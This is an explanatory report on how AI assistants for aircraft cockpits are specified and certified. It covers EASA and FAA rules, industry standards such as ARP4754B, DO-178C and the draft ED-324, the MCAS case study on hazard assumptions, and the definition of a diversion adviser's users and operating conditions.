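# Specifying and Assuring AI Assistants in Avionics Systems

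## AI assistants in aircraft and how aircraft systems are approved

An AI assistant in an aircraft is a function, built wholly or partly on artificial intelligence, that supports the crew's perception, decisions or actions. Many assistants do not use language. Before an assistant can be installed in a cockpit, an aviation authority must approve it as part of an aircraft system, under the same airworthiness rules that cover a fuel gauge or an autopilot. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Specifying an assistant means writing down what it must do, under which conditions and how well. Assuring it means producing enough evidence, before anyone relies on it in flight, that it does those things and that its failures stay within tolerable bounds.

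### Three assistants and four levels

Pilots who fly by sight have to spot other aircraft themselves, and they sometimes spot them late. PilotEye, which began as a joint product of the AI company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, helps by using cameras and a neural network to detect traffic. It shows the traffic it detects on a cockpit display, and Aerospace Testing International reports that it works with any standards-based traffic display. The pilot still watches for traffic, decides how to respond and steers the aircraft.

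A diversion adviser works on a slower problem. If an airliner can't continue to its destination because of a sick passenger or a failing generator, the crew need another airport. The nearest one may have fog, a short runway or no hospital. The adviser ranks the candidates and explains the ranking. This adviser is a constructed example, but developers are already close to building one. AVweb describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. In September 2026, EASA picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for aviation AI. Kairós stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

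The third assistant answers questions from the manuals. An airliner's flight manual, its minimum equipment list (the faults it may still depart with) and the airline's own procedures run to thousands of pages, and a pilot with a failed fuel pump needs just one paragraph. A language model can find that paragraph and put it in plain words, but it can also return a fluent answer from the manual for a different variant of the aircraft. Software on a tablet that the pilot carries aboard falls mainly under the rules for flight operations, while software in the instrument panel is installed equipment and needs airworthiness approval.

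EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sorts AI systems into four levels by how they relate to the human user. At Level 0, the system acquires and analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision. At Level 1, augmentation and assistance, the system helps people acquire information, analyse it or make decisions. At Level 2, the system cooperates or collaborates with people, and makes decisions or takes actions automatically while people oversee it. Level 3, advanced automation, covers operations with limited or no real-time human intervention.

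All three assistants are Level 1 as described, but a change in design details could make one Level 2 even if its model stayed the same. For example, the diversion adviser would be Level 2 if it loaded the new route into the flight computer by itself and left the crew a chance to cancel.

Aviation grades the seriousness of failures on a separate scale from these levels, and that scale determines how much work the developer has to do. A Level 1 adviser could contribute to an accident by directing an aircraft low on fuel towards a closed airport, and so do more harm than a Level 2 system that manages the cabin lighting.

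### From the aircraft down to a piece of software

Regulators certify an algorithm only as part of an aircraft design. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, requests either a type certificate for a whole aircraft design or a supplemental type certificate to modify a design that already has one. PilotEye is on the second route.

Engineers get from the aircraft down to a program in steps. An aircraft has functions, such as keeping clear of other traffic or keeping the cabin breathable. Systems carry out the functions. A system consists of items, the hardware and software elements at the lowest level at which anyone allocates requirements. Different documents apply at different points on this chain, and the core set for large aeroplanes looks like this. ("CS" stands for EASA's certification specifications, "FAR" is the customary name for the US federal regulations, and the ED numbers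 are the European editions of the same standards.)

| Document | Applies to | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| CS/FAR 25.1301 | Installed equipment | Its kind and design must suit its intended function, which is the job the applicant declares it is there to do |
| CS/FAR 25.1302 | Equipment the flight crew uses | Crews must get the controls and information their tasks need; the equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous; crews must be able to manage their errors |
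| CS/FAR 25.1309 | Systems, alone and in combination | They must perform as intended in foreseeable conditions, and the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be |
| ARP4754B / ED-79B | Aircraft and systems | The development process: defining functions, writing requirements, allocating them to systems and items, checking them |
| ARP4761A / ED-135 | Aircraft, systems and equipment | The methods of safety assessment, starting with the functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and classes each by severity |
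| DO-178C / ED-12C | Software items | Planning, requirements, code, tests and records for airborne software |
| DO-254 / ED-80 | Electronic hardware items | The same kind of discipline for complex circuits |

The first three rows have legal force. In the United States they are regulations, and in Europe they bind an applicant once EASA includes them in the certification basis, the agreed list of requirements for that project. Small aeroplanes and helicopters have their own codes, but as the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) points out, the equipment rules across all of them amount to the same two requirements: a system performs its intended function, and it does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. Both apply however a system is built, so a neural network has to meet them just as a mechanical altimeter does.

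The other four documents come from industry bodies: SAE International for the ARPs, the American organisation RTCA for the DOs, and EUROCAE, the European standards organisation for aviation equipment, for the EDs. These standards are not law. An authority accepts them as one way of showing compliance, and an applicant may propose another. For example, when the FAA accepted an updated industry specification in November 2026 for 65 sections of its small-aeroplane code, its notice stated that conformity "is voluntary only", as AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports, and manufacturers may still propose alternatives for the FAA to judge. In practice most applicants follow the standards, because arguing for their own method takes time and risks a refusal late in the project.

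### One requirement, from cabin to test

The vocabulary of this work is easier to learn from a system without AI, such as the warning that sounds when an airliner loses cabin pressure. In the example below, the 10,000-foot threshold is real, but the other figures are invented.

A requirement is a statement of what something must do or be, precise enough for someone to check. At the top stands an aircraft function, keeping the people on board conscious, and one aircraft-level requirement that follows from it: the aircraft shall warn the crew when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet. (Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure as the air in the cabin.) The engineers turn this into a system requirement: the horn shall sound within 2 seconds of the crossing. Then they divide the work among items. The pressure sensor has to read within 200 feet of the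 truth, the horn has to respond to a signal, and the software receives this requirement: *when five consecutive readings, 100 milliseconds apart, are all 9,800 feet or more, switch the warning on within 100 milliseconds.*

A sensor that reads 200 feet low shows 9,800 when the true value is 10,000, so a software threshold of 10,000 would miss the crossing. Five readings take at most 0.5 seconds from the crossing and the output adds 0.1, which leaves 1.4 of the 2 seconds for the sensor's lag and the horn. The requirement for five readings does not follow directly from a higher-level requirement. A designer chose that number so that one spike of electrical noise would not set off the horn. Engineers call a requirement that arises from a design decision in this way a derived requirement. Safety analysts review it because a delay that looks harmless to a programmer may be unsafe in flight.

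Verification means checking that the implementation meets the requirements. For example, a tester feeds the software four readings of 9,800 followed by one of 9,700 and checks that the warning stays off. The tester also feeds it five readings of 9,800, checks that the warning comes on, and measures the delay.

Validation is the check that the requirements are correct and complete. Software can pass every test and still have a requirement missing. For example, the airport of El Alto in Bolivia lies at about 13,300 feet, and an airliner landing there has to bring its cabin up to the airport's altitude before the doors open. The software would sound the horn on every approach, exactly as specified, and the crew would learn to ignore it. Testing can't reveal the missing requirement, because the tests are based on the written requirements.

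Traceability is the set of recorded links between each requirement, its source, its implementation and its evidence. A reviewer can follow these links from the passengers' need for oxygen down to the test that uses the value 9,700 feet, or from any line of code back to the requirement it implements. A line of code that traces to no requirement is a problem because it may do something that nobody intended.

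The development assurance level determines how much of this work a developer must do. It ranges from A, the most rigorous, to E, depending on how severe the consequences could be if the function fails. For software, DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level C, tests must exercise every statement in the code. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. The level measures the rigour of the development process, not how often the software will be wrong.

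### What a trained model changes

Nobody knows how to write a complete requirement for a program that finds aircraft in a camera image, as can be done for the horn. A light aircraft several kilometres away appears as a smudge a few pixels across, and so does a bird, a speck on the lens or a gap in a cloud.

So the engineers do something else. They write a fairly short program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, the weights. The program multiplies the brightness of the pixels by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers until a single number between 0 and 1 comes out, to be read as the model's score for "there is an aircraft here". With random weights the output is worthless. Then training starts. The engineers supply images that people have labelled, and a training program compares each output with the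 label. If an image shows an aircraft and the output is 0.3, the error is large. The program works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and shifts every weight a little in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

After many rounds of training, the errors on the training images are small. The engineers then freeze the weights, which go into the aircraft with the short program that applies them.

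People chose the network's structure, the measure of error and the images, but they did not write the weights, which determine its behaviour. A reviewer can get an explanation for the figure of 9,800 in the cabin warning, but no requirement explains any one of the network's millions of weights, and no particular set of them means "helicopter against a dark hillside". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by their joint committee on AI, similarly states that humans cannot directly understand the model's complex design, and that the detailed design the machine develops does not trace directly to functional needs. The committee's analysis goes back to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of how far the existing approach to certification fits machine learning. EASA says more cautiously that learned behaviour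 "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from one level to the next. The FAA attributes the problem to the older methods' assumption that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

A model with frozen weights, on suitable hardware, gives the same output for the same image every time. It is therefore misleading, though common, to describe the problem as non-determinism, as the scope statement on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page does when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. WG-114 is the European half of that committee. The problem is that engineers can't know in advance what the model will do with an image nobody has tried, and aircraft encounter such images constantly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor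 information as typical sources of difficulty.

Repeatability depends on freezing the system. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as the designer left it, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Because learning AI changes after approval, the evidence gathered beforehand soon describes an earlier version of the system, and the agency wants separate assurance methods for the two types. Only learned AI is an option for the assistants in this section.

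The joint committee has proposed adding a level between system and item for trained models, called the machine-learning constituent. A constituent is a bounded set of hardware or software items, at least one of which contains a trained model, and the developer assures it as a single entity. Under the draft, it can also be part of one item. The ordinary system process applies above the constituent. Around it, ordinary software follows DO-178C and ordinary circuits follow DO-254.

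### The rules as of December 2026

In December 2026, most of the binding rules for an applicant with an AI assistant are older than the technology. They are in the airworthiness codes, including 25.1301, 25.1302 and 25.1309 or their counterparts for smaller aircraft. Authorities currently have one way to impose AI-specific requirements. When a design has a novel feature that the code does not adequately cover, the authority can write a special condition that binds that project. EASA is using special conditions in this way. Its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, spoke of several AI certification projects and of updates to special conditions for large aeroplanes, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

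The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but it applies to aircraft only indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the basic EU aviation regulation, and aviation rules are then supposed to incorporate the act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's response so far is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which EASA says proposes "detailed specifications" for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The nonbinding proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which would include all three assistants above. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb found that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting the agency's responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to the separate domains of aviation. Until it is published, avionics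 developers have the general requirements but not the details of how they apply to aircraft.

EASA's concept papers on AI are technical guidance that the agency uses to try out ideas that may later become rules. Issue 02 of March 2024 covers Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap, with a consolidation phase to follow. Issue 02 is therefore the most directly useful European text for a Level 1 assistant while the proposed Issue 03 is under revision.

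The FAA's 2024 roadmap, the main public statement of its approach, sets out principles and plans but imposes no requirements. It starts from the position that existing aviation requirements apply to AI except where they prove inadequate, and that industry should begin with lower-risk uses. It also states that "the industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". One of its principles is that engineers should describe and treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. AI can perform autopilot functions, but it cannot be a copilot or a member of the crew, because it is not accountable for anything. This wording matters in practice because if a company sells a diversion adviser as a digital colleague, pilots may expect it to hesitate and show some doubt when it fails, as a colleague would, and the company has blurred who answers for the recommendation.

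SAE and EUROCAE have been trying to supply the missing method since 2019. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page still listed their joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, as a draft with a target date of 31 December. No report of its publication had surfaced by December. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and left about 1,800 comments to work through. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the text to outside comment that August, when the committee's target was still June 2026. In EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation's president describes the standard as the first international one of its kind and as still under development.

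The August 2025 draft from SAE International and EUROCAE limits the first issue of the standard to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and to assurance level C at most. If the hazard assessment requires a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard. It does not cover human factors or information security. The traffic detector fits these limits well. The diversion adviser fits if its model learns from labelled cases and the hazard assessment finds its worst failures mild enough. The manual-search assistant hardly fits, because a language model gets most of its ability from predicting unlabelled text, and developers often refine it with reinforcement learning, which the committee has put off to a second issue. Supporting volumes, including one of worked use cases, have target dates in June 2027.

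Even after publication, ED-324 would be an industry standard like ARP4754B and DO-178C, and an authority would still have to accept it. Older standards can also need clarification while in use. In June 2026, SAE International issued its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), with advice on areas of that standard that may need explaining before engineers can apply them and a reminder that the contents are recommendations, not regulatory requirements.

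### Certified products

The traffic detector is the obvious candidate for a first approval, but its expected date has repeatedly slipped. Daedalean applied in December 2021 and at one time planned level C approval for 2023, with an emergency landing function at level B a year later. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), which covers both PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, gave the end of that year and reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits. Such audits normally cover the plans, development, verification and final evidence in that order, so the regulators probably had yet to audit verification, which is the hardest part for a trained model. AOPA, the American pilots' association, wrote in October 2025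 that no safety-critical AI technology had been certified for civil aviation. EASA's Soudain then spoke of approval in early 2026.

No approval of the detector had been reported by December 2026. It has most likely not been approved, since both regulators and the company would have every reason to announce a first of this kind, but a lack of press reports is weaker evidence than an entry in a certification database. Dubois named runway-overrun alerting as a possible earlier case in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, but no approval of that has been reported either.

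A Level 1 aid at level C has no known approval five years after the application, which should make anyone wary of announced dates for more ambitious assistants. Such a delay is also to be expected of a first project. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had tested the new regulatory concepts in practice before his company's application, so the regulators were working out the method on the same product they were judging. The doubt extends beyond one company. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

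Machine learning has already entered the cockpit if one counts its use as a design method. The FAA notes that ACAS X, the newest set of standards for airborne collision avoidance, replaced hand-built scenarios with weighted risk models that engineers developed through machine learning. Collision avoidance has a long regulatory history, and a neural network that interprets raw camera images for a pilot is harder to approve.

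## Why assurance starts with the whole system

Aviation engineers begin with the aircraft and its hazards, and only then ask what the model has to achieve. A company that has trained a good detector therefore cannot have an authority approve its accuracy once and then sell it into many cockpits, as the company would like. The argument for starting with the aircraft would also hold for a valve or a gyroscope, and it rests on two premises that are hard to dispute.

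### From harm to an error rate

The first premise is that a wrong output harms an aircraft or the people in it only when a person or another machine acts on it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA's guidance, therefore judges a learned component by its effect on the aircraft. The component must contribute correctly to the aircraft's functions, and it must not cause or contribute to aircraft-level conditions that can result in harm.

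The second premise is that the effect of a wrong output depends on what receives it, which may be a display, a brake valve or a pilot who is looking elsewhere. It also depends on the aircraft. For large aeroplanes, assurance levels A to E correspond to failures classed as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and having no safety effect. Yet the FAA considers that level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, loss of control is catastrophic, so the same system would need level A.

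Engineers therefore cannot judge the severity of an error from the model alone. They cannot set an acceptable error rate from it either, because the airworthiness rules tie the tolerable frequency of a failure to its severity. Developers usually report averages over a dataset, such as the share of test images a model gets wrong. Agogino and colleagues note that such metrics "do not readily relate to safety objectives". An average gives an error at walking pace on an empty taxiway the same weight as an error at take-off speed.

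### One detector, installed twice

Suppose a camera in the nose of an airliner feeds a neural network that detects vehicles on the runway. (The example and its figures are invented.) The network processes 30 images a second, and in tests it reports a vehicle that isn't there in one image in 100,000.

In the first installation, the output goes to a cockpit display. A false detection in one image puts a symbol on the screen for a thirtieth of a second, and probably no one sees it. If the network misses a vehicle, the pilots are about as well off as they would be without the equipment, as long as they are still looking out of the window. If they have come to watch the display instead after a year of uneventful landings, a miss leaves them worse off than having no equipment, even though the network is as accurate as before.

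Then another company connects the same output to the automatic brakes. The figures in the network's test report are the same as they were for the display. A take-off roll of 35 seconds produces 1,050 images, so if the false detections are scattered evenly, about one take-off in 95 contains one. If a single detection is enough to apply the brakes, the aircraft will occasionally brake hard for no reason. At 40 knots, this frightens people and delays the flight. Near take-off speed, with too little runway left to stop, the aircraft may run off the end.

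The designers could respond by requiring ten detections in a row, which takes a third of a second, before the brakes act. Scattered false detections would then be practically harmless. But if the false detections all came from a wet patch at one airport that looks like a van, they would arrive one after another and the brakes would come on anyway. The figure of one in 100,000 fits both cases. Whether that rate is good enough depends on what uses the output, how long a detection has to last, how fast the aircraft is moving and whether the errors cluster. Engineers can learn only whether the errors cluster by testing the network, and they might not think to measure that unless they knew the other three. An independent monitor on the brakes would also affect whether the rate is good enough.

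### MCAS

The errors described so far were wrong outputs, but software can also do harm while meeting its requirements, as with the cabin warning on the approach to El Alto. The best-documented recent case, the Boeing 737 MAX, involves no AI. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control computer function that lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

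*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), describes the original logic of MCAS. The system activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack measured by either of two sensors exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the resulting stabilizer movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If they did and the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

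Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During development, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on a single command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, according to Bellamy (2019), a journalist who reported on the Indonesian investigation. After a change in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, later examined the certification. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes MCAS as changing from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The team found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension.

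The hazard in question was that MCAS might move the stabilizer to its limit when it should not. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about what the pilots would do then:

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act at once to relieve heavy forces on the control column, for example by re-trimming.
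- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, it classified the hazard as major, two steps below catastrophic. A major failure may reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload, and the rules allow it if its probability is "remote".

The simulator tests behind the classification simulated the stabilizer movement without its cause, because Boeing reasoned that the tests concerned how pilots responded, whatever the cause. But one likely cause, a sensor reading far too high, also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings.

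In October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker went off as the aircraft lifted its nose, and alerts followed. In one six-minute period, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every push except the last few, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then issued an emergency directive with more detailed instructions for pilots. In March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer trim and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. It crashed with 157 people on board.

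The day before, a different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The captain switched the trim motor off, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. Pilots could therefore handle the failure, but the safety assessment had assumed they would do so promptly, and none of the three crews responded as assumed. The NTSB was working from preliminary evidence, but the final Indonesian report reached the same view a month later. That report, as quoted by AirlineRatings, calls the assumptions about crew response "incorrect and inconsistent" with a hazard classification of major.

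AirInsight quotes the Indonesian conclusion that this classification, major, did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A classification of catastrophic would have ruled out the design, because one bad sensor could start the whole sequence, and the fail-safe principle for large aeroplanes does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. An assumption about pilots' reactions therefore helped a single-sensor design win approval. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset as its first two safety issues.

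The flight data match the description of how MCAS was supposed to work. With the flaps in and the reading high, the stabilizer moved for about ten seconds, then moved again about five seconds after the pilots trimmed against it. A tester who checked the software against that description would have passed it. MCAS was not required to compare the two sensors, or to stop after one movement. JATR's covering letter states more generally that compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety, because in complex systems the rules will not cover every scenario.

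Boeing did assess hazards for the aircraft and its systems, but JATR criticized it because nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The case therefore suggests that engineers need to start with the whole system and return to it whenever the function grows. It should also worry anyone who works with trained models. Reviewers missed the danger of MCAS even though its activation rule fits into one sentence, and a neural network has no such rule to read.

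### Two objections

Some engineers doubt that a model's faults should be sought at the system level, because system objectives are coarse. "The system shall not brake without cause" is a sound requirement, but engineers could not tell from it that the network mistakes wet patches for vans, and an aircraft with this weakness could pass its system tests if they took place on dry days. For conventional equipment, analysts search for hidden weaknesses with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part could fail and what would follow. But the FAA warns that a learned model's anomalous behaviour may not be "even identifiable".

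The number of possible situations also makes exhaustive testing impractical. Taking ten things that affect a runway image, such as the height of the sun, rain and dirt on the lens, and dividing each into just five steps gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten test landings a day, covering them would take more than 2,600 years. Agogino and colleagues accept that complete sampling is infeasible, so engineers can only estimate a model's performance from samples. Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, does not help either, because a neural network's ability to tell a van from a puddle lies in its weights rather than its code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input ran 100% of a neural network's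 code.

Both objections are factually correct, and they rule out testing only the finished aircraft. Starting at the system level still requires engineers to produce evidence about the model, and the hazard analysis determines what that evidence has to show. For the braking detector, they need to count false detections that last ten images or more at high speed, and look for whatever makes them cluster. Without the analysis, they could spend a year improving an average that has little to do with running off the runway. Agogino and colleagues describe the same order of work. The safety requirements for a learned component set out what is needed to control its contribution to system failures. The component then needs its own evidence, for example that it performs as required on new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the item, with further tests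 at system and aircraft level to analyse failures.

Engineers also have to bring findings about components back to the system level. If they can't make the network reliable on wet runways, they may have to exclude wet runways from the operating conditions, which can change the system's requirements, safety assessment and architecture. Boeing worked in both directions when it redesigned MCAS. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing had to explain how its aircraft and system hazard assessments formed a single top-down analysis and how a bottom-up failure analysis verified it, and that the board accepted the explanation.

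This reply answers the objection about numbers better than the one about coarseness. Engineers can use a hazard analysis to work out which faults would matter, but it can't guarantee that they will find them. They would not derive a test for wet patches that look like vans from a system requirement. Someone has to come across such a fault unexpectedly while probing the model, so part of the work on the component has to be an open-ended search.

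Much of the research is about that work. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group from French industry and research, concentrates on machine-learning subsystems and algorithms. Only resilience, one of its seven main challenges, deals with the system level. The others include data quality, robustness and explainability. This division of labour is reasonable, but a developer who worked through only those other six would not know how much robustness a particular aircraft needs.

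### Does ARP4754 suffice at system level?

Dmitriev and colleagues think ARP4754, the existing standard for the top level, can be applied to a trained model. ARP4754A, the edition in force when they wrote, sets objectives for defining and validating requirements and architecture, and for integrating and verifying the components. They regard these as "black-box" goals that do not depend on the technology inside a component, so a developer can meet them for machine learning by standard methods.

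The three researchers give this claim one paragraph in a paper mostly about software. The claim depends on an arrangement they describe earlier, in which system engineers train the network and hand it over, finished, to the software team. The software team treats the network as low-level requirements, the detailed specification from which programmers write code. At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so tracing the weights, which the researchers agree is impossible, isn't required. They limit their overall conclusion to level D and to networks that do not change in operation.

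The FAA concludes that the existing guidance for software and complex hardware is not adequate. It accepts that ARP4754A and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761, can set the assurance level for a learned item, but calls this a starting point. One level down, it says, the links between higher and lower requirements "are broken", because the lower-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself.

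Both positions accept the standard for classifying hazards and setting levels, and both locate the difficulty in the model. Above level D, the FAA's account is more convincing. Showing that one layer of requirements fully covers the layer above is validation, which is a large part of what ARP4754 is for. Having system engineers do the training moves the gap into their part of the process without closing it. Even where standard methods can meet the objectives, a project may not have met them. Boeing chose to follow ARP4754A for the 737 MAX, which used conventional software, and JATR still identified areas where Boeing's processes needed improvement to meet the objectives more robustly.

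The assurance level the runway detector needs depends on how it is installed. If the worst failures of the display version are minor, it needs level D, which the argument of Dmitriev and colleagues covers. A failure of the braking version could send an airliner off the end of a runway, so that version probably needs level B or A. Neither their argument nor the draft ED-324, which stops at level C, covers those levels.

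## Defining the assistant's task and operating conditions

Before anyone can assess the hazards of a diversion adviser, someone must write down who reads its recommendations, what those readers do next, and on which flights they may use it. Engineers write this description before choosing a model and keep returning to it, because the training data, tests and flight manual limits must all match it.

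### The order of work

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA sets out the work as numbered objectives for the applicant. They come to six steps.

| Step | What it produces | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Name the users and their goals | A list of everyone who interacts with the system, with roles, responsibilities and assumed training | Pilots and their airlines |
| Write the concept of operations | A description of who uses the system, when and for what, told in scenarios | Pilots, airlines, human-factors specialists, the authority |
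| Divide the tasks | A list that gives each task to the crew or to the assistant | Pilots, safety analysts |
| Decompose the function | A tree of functions, each assigned to a part of the system and marked as AI or conventional | System engineers, safety analysts |
| State the operational domain | The conditions, with ranges, in which the whole system has to work | Pilots, system engineers, the authority |
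| Derive the operational design domain | The conditions for the machine-learning constituent, in terms of the data it receives | System engineers, data engineers, subject-matter experts |

EASA specifies only part of the right-hand column. It expects applicants to involve user representatives from planning through certification and to document how they used the representatives' input. It also expects subject-matter experts to review the operational design domain. The other entries are a judgement about who would have to redo their own work if the document were wrong.

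EASA leaves the choice of tools and formats to the applicant. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose a set of tools and formats. They define the operational domain before decomposing the function. Either order works as long as the engineers go back and check the earlier step, because a new row in the table of conditions may require a new scenario in the concept of operations, and a rewritten scenario may require a new row.

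EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for only the machine-learning constituent, but carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle. They also build this domain from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), written by a group with members at NASA's Ames center and Airbus, starts from explicit parameters and categories of data instead.

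### The diversion adviser and its users

The adviser in this example is for a twin-engine airliner that flies within Europe. All figures in the example are invented. The users are the two pilots, who are both licensed for the aircraft type and have taken a half-day course on the adviser. The captain decides where to land and is responsible for that decision. Whichever pilot is not flying operates the adviser's page on the display. The pilots' goal is to land safely at an airport that suits the problem on board. The adviser supports one high-level task, choosing that airport.

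The concept of operations describes this use in scenarios that a pilot can read and correct. In the main one, a passenger collapses while the aircraft is at 37,000 feet over the Bay of Biscay. The pilot who is not flying opens the page and selects "medical". The adviser uses the aircraft's position, fuel and fault messages, weather reports and closure notices received by datalink, and a database of airports. Within seconds it shows a ranked list of up to three airports, with the flying time, fuel on landing, runway length, weather, age of the weather report, and main reasons for the rank of each. The pilots check the first airport against their own charts, the captain chooses, and the other pilot types the new route into the flight management computer.

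EASA also wants scenarios for degraded operation. In one, the datalink has failed and the newest weather report is 70 minutes old, so the adviser shows no ranking and the crew use their charts and the radio instead.

The adviser starts only when the crew requests it and gives one of three reasons: medical, technical, or destination unavailable. It does not load a route, call air traffic control or appear on the screen unasked. Crews do not use it for an uncontrolled fire or the loss of both engines, because there is no time to compare hospitals and the emergency checklist applies.

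Engineers and pilots divide the tasks by going through the scenarios action by action. EASA uses the term allocation scheme for all the tasks that could fall to either the crew or the system, and allocation pattern for who has which task at a given moment. The adviser's allocation pattern never changes. The adviser collects, calculates and ranks, while the pilots check, decide and act. Under EASA's principles, a task cannot belong to both the crew and the system at the same time, so "check the weather" is too vague. The adviser could compare each report with the landing minima, and the pilots could judge whether the weather is about to change. Without that split, the pilots may assume that the adviser has allowed for an approaching storm, while its designers assume that the pilots will.

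The adviser falls under Level 1B, the upper half of EASA's Level 1, because it supports a decision rather than only presenting information. An applicant has to classify a system by the highest level any of its functions reaches and, when in doubt, assume the higher level.

### Whether the pilot is part of the system

The European research project HAIKU has worked on an assistant similar to this adviser. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (Dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024), a short paper for the systems engineering society INCOSE, describes an assistant that helps pilots re-route around weather or choose an alternate airport. The group includes engineers from Embraer and Thales. Pilot and assistant communicate through "operational intentions", presumably aims such as staying south of a storm, so the pilot does not have to specify every waypoint.

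The paper defines the system under specification as the pilot and the assistant together. This is unusual because engineers often treat the pilot as a fixed interface to the equipment.

With the wider boundary, the first requirements apply to the pilots and the assistant as a pair. For the diversion adviser, the equipment might be required to show a ranking within 5 seconds, while the pair would be required to settle on a suitable airport within 3 minutes. If the pilots needed 4 minutes to check the adviser's explanations, the pair would fail its requirement even though the equipment had met its own, and might take longer than a crew with paper charts. The engineers can also vary the human half of the design, including who does which task, who has authority over what, and how much of the assistant's reasoning the pilot sees.

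Dos Reis and colleagues explore these choices by interviewing experts, trying out rough prototypes and running human-in-the-loop simulations. They look for hazards using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts draw the team as control loops and ask how each command or missing piece of feedback could lead to harm.

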